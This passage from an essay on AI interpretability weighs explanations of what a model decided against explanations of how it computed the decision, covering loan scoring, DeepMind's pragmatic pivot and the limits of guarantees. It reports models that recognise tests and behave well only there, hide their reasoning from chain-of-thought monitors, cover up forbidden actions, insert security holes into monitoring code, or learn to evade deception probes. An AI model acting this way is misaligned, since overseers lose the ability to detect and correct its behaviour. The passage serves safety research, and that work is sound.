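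In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the argument as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and that if so, the worry that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is the weak one. People may accept poor explanations from a loan officer because they can't get better ones. A lender can rerun its model on the same applicant with one fact changed, but nobody can do that with a loan officer who remembers the first interview. When a better explanation is easy to get, the fact that humans couldn't have supplied it is a poor reason to do without it.

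Stated reasons may also not be what caused the decision. Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Claude did the same when it said it carried the 1, and so do models that follow a hint without mentioning it. People and machines may well be equally unreliable here, but that doesn't help the applicant. If the loan officer refused her because of her clothes but cited her income, she may come back with a higher income and be refused again. She needs a what-explanation that somebody has tested by changing the facts and watching the decision, though it still doesn't have to include the steps of the computation.

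Experts, too, sometimes need only a what-explanation. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Presumably these patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who learned that asthma lowers the predicted risk could spot this danger. The doctor would not need the steps of the calculation, because the mistake concerns how hospitals treat these patients.

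Accidents are a better argument for examining how software computes its decisions. Before the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people, a faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max, and the control software pushed its nose down. It is correct to explain that the software did this because the sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers also have to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. That reliance is a fact about what the software based its decision on, and a tester could discover it by feeding in false readings from each sensor in turn, so the case gives only limited support for explaining the computation itself. Engineers do need to understand the steps of the computation when they design a safer version.

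Some decisions have no ordinary reason. An image classifier might label a picture "dog" partly because of one pixel's value raised to the seventh power and divided by the cube of another's. Everyday language has no name for this quantity, so nobody could give the kind of reason Mary gives for staying in. A researcher could still report which changes to the picture would alter the label.

### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

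In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have clear results.

In their main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly corrected for the model recognising tests, so the rate in real use may not be 8%, but the increase shows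 that 0% was misleading.

The correction depended on knowing that the model behaved well partly because it registered the situation as a test. This is a what-explanation based on evidence from inside the model, and it did not require knowing how the weights recognise a test. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda added that this simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The team therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when those fail.

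The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately for a given level of sparsity. But the researchers couldn't say what a smaller error meant, or how small it would have to be before they understood a model. They learned more from tasks with measurable results, though much of it was disappointing. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think that anything close to complete reverse engineering is far out of reach, but they don't call reverse engineering useless or want all work on it to stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

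Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers therefore now need to detect reasoning that a model doesn't write out and to establish why it acted as it did.

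DeepMind's team doubts that full reverse engineering is feasible, and Anthropic's team has more pressing work. Neither reason implies that an explanation of how the parameters compute a decision would be worthless.

Some readers thought DeepMind's team was giving up too much. One commenter on the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking for results within ten years steers researchers away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps.

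*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that don't, and that if both are judged on the same metric, researchers will keep whatever improves it, even though it may not explain anything. This is a real danger when a task measures only a change in behaviour, because steering can change behaviour without showing how the model computes it. But a proxy task can also test knowledge of the algorithm. Predicting the side effects of an edit or proving a tight bound on a network's accuracy would measure understanding better than reconstruction error does.

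The doubts about feasibility may also be too strong. After his work on neurons, Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared.

### What still requires the algorithm

In an early paper that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and others hoped that reverse engineering might even let people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. No collection of explanations of what a model decided can provide this.

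Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that models can be tricked into revealing dangerous knowledge in so many ways that developers learn of each one only when somebody tries it. If developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically. He also says that companies avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully limit its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm.

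Suppose the lender promises that a higher income will never lower anyone's score. If the formula is 3 × income − 2 × debt, the promise holds for every possible applicant because the 3 is positive. With a neural network, the lender could test a million applicants and still miss a combination of inputs for which the promise fails. A monitor would detect the failure only when such an applicant applied. To rule out such failures in advance, the lender has to know enough about how the network computes the score to reason about applicants it has never seen.

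Some guarantees don't require knowing how the model's parameters compute its decision. The lender can add a line of code that caps every loan at €10,000, whatever the model decides. This works because a simple program can check whether a loan is too large. The same approach can't guarantee that a model never helps someone build a weapon, because no comparably simple program can identify every answer that would help.

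Guarantees based on understanding a large model's internals are unlikely. Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin summed up the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Compact proofs so far cover only small networks.

Editing is a less extreme case. The same what-explanation can fit two models that need different edits. Suppose a regulator orders the lender to stop using debt. In the first model, an engineer can change the weight −2 to 0, which raises the score of the applicant with income 4 and debt 5 from 2 to 12. The lender's second model computes income minus debt, doubles the result and adds income. An engineer who knows only that the intermediate result depends on debt might ablate that result. The score would then be 4, because this also removes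 two thirds of the influence of income. Cutting only the connection from debt to the intermediate result gives the correct score of 12.

The engineer could avoid the problem by entering a debt of zero for everyone, which gives 12 in both models. That works only because debt is a separate input. If the engineer is told to stop the model from inferring applicants' ethnicity from their addresses and spending, there is no ethnicity input to blank out. The engineer has to find out where the model combines this information and what else it uses the result for. The two features for "green" that Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied are a similar case, since their labels didn't show which one would change the answer.

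Retraining is the usual alternative. It doesn't require an explanation of the steps the model computes, and with enough examples it can have fewer side effects than an edit by hand, as it did with the emoticons. But if an edit is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge permanently, a change in the answers isn't enough, because the knowledge may still be in the model even if its answers no longer show it.

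### Which explanation each task needs

| Task | Explanation that usually suffices | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | What, for the person's own case | The person suspects that the explanation is false, and an auditor has to examine the model |
| Monitoring a model in use | What, read from text or activations | The signal stops accompanying the behaviour |
| Finding the root cause of a bad action | What, including internal grounds, together with the training history | The cause is a faulty step in the computation |
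| Editing a behaviour | What, if there are plenty of examples for retraining | Side effects matter, or the change has to be permanent |
| Ruling a behaviour out on all inputs | How, in enough detail for a proof | The network is too large for such a proof, and only outside limits remain |

Monitoring requires the least understanding of how a model computes its decisions. A probe that detects only a by-product of deception can still be useful, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. But the by-product may stop accompanying deception. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever the probe gives a warning, the model may learn to deceive without producing the by-product.

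Finding a root cause requires more, because the explanation has to distinguish between causes that call for different responses. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code of a monitoring system. If it did so deliberately, its developers should raise the alarm and look for the same tendency elsewhere. If it was confused, an ordinary correction may be enough. To tell which happened, developers need to know whether the model represented the change as a security hole and whether it acted because of that. Activation-reading tools can suggest an answer, and interventions can test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents use their written descriptions of activations to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

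But some bad actions have no such grounds, like the small language model linking a verb to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. To correct that error, an engineer has to know the rule by which the model's weights match the two words.
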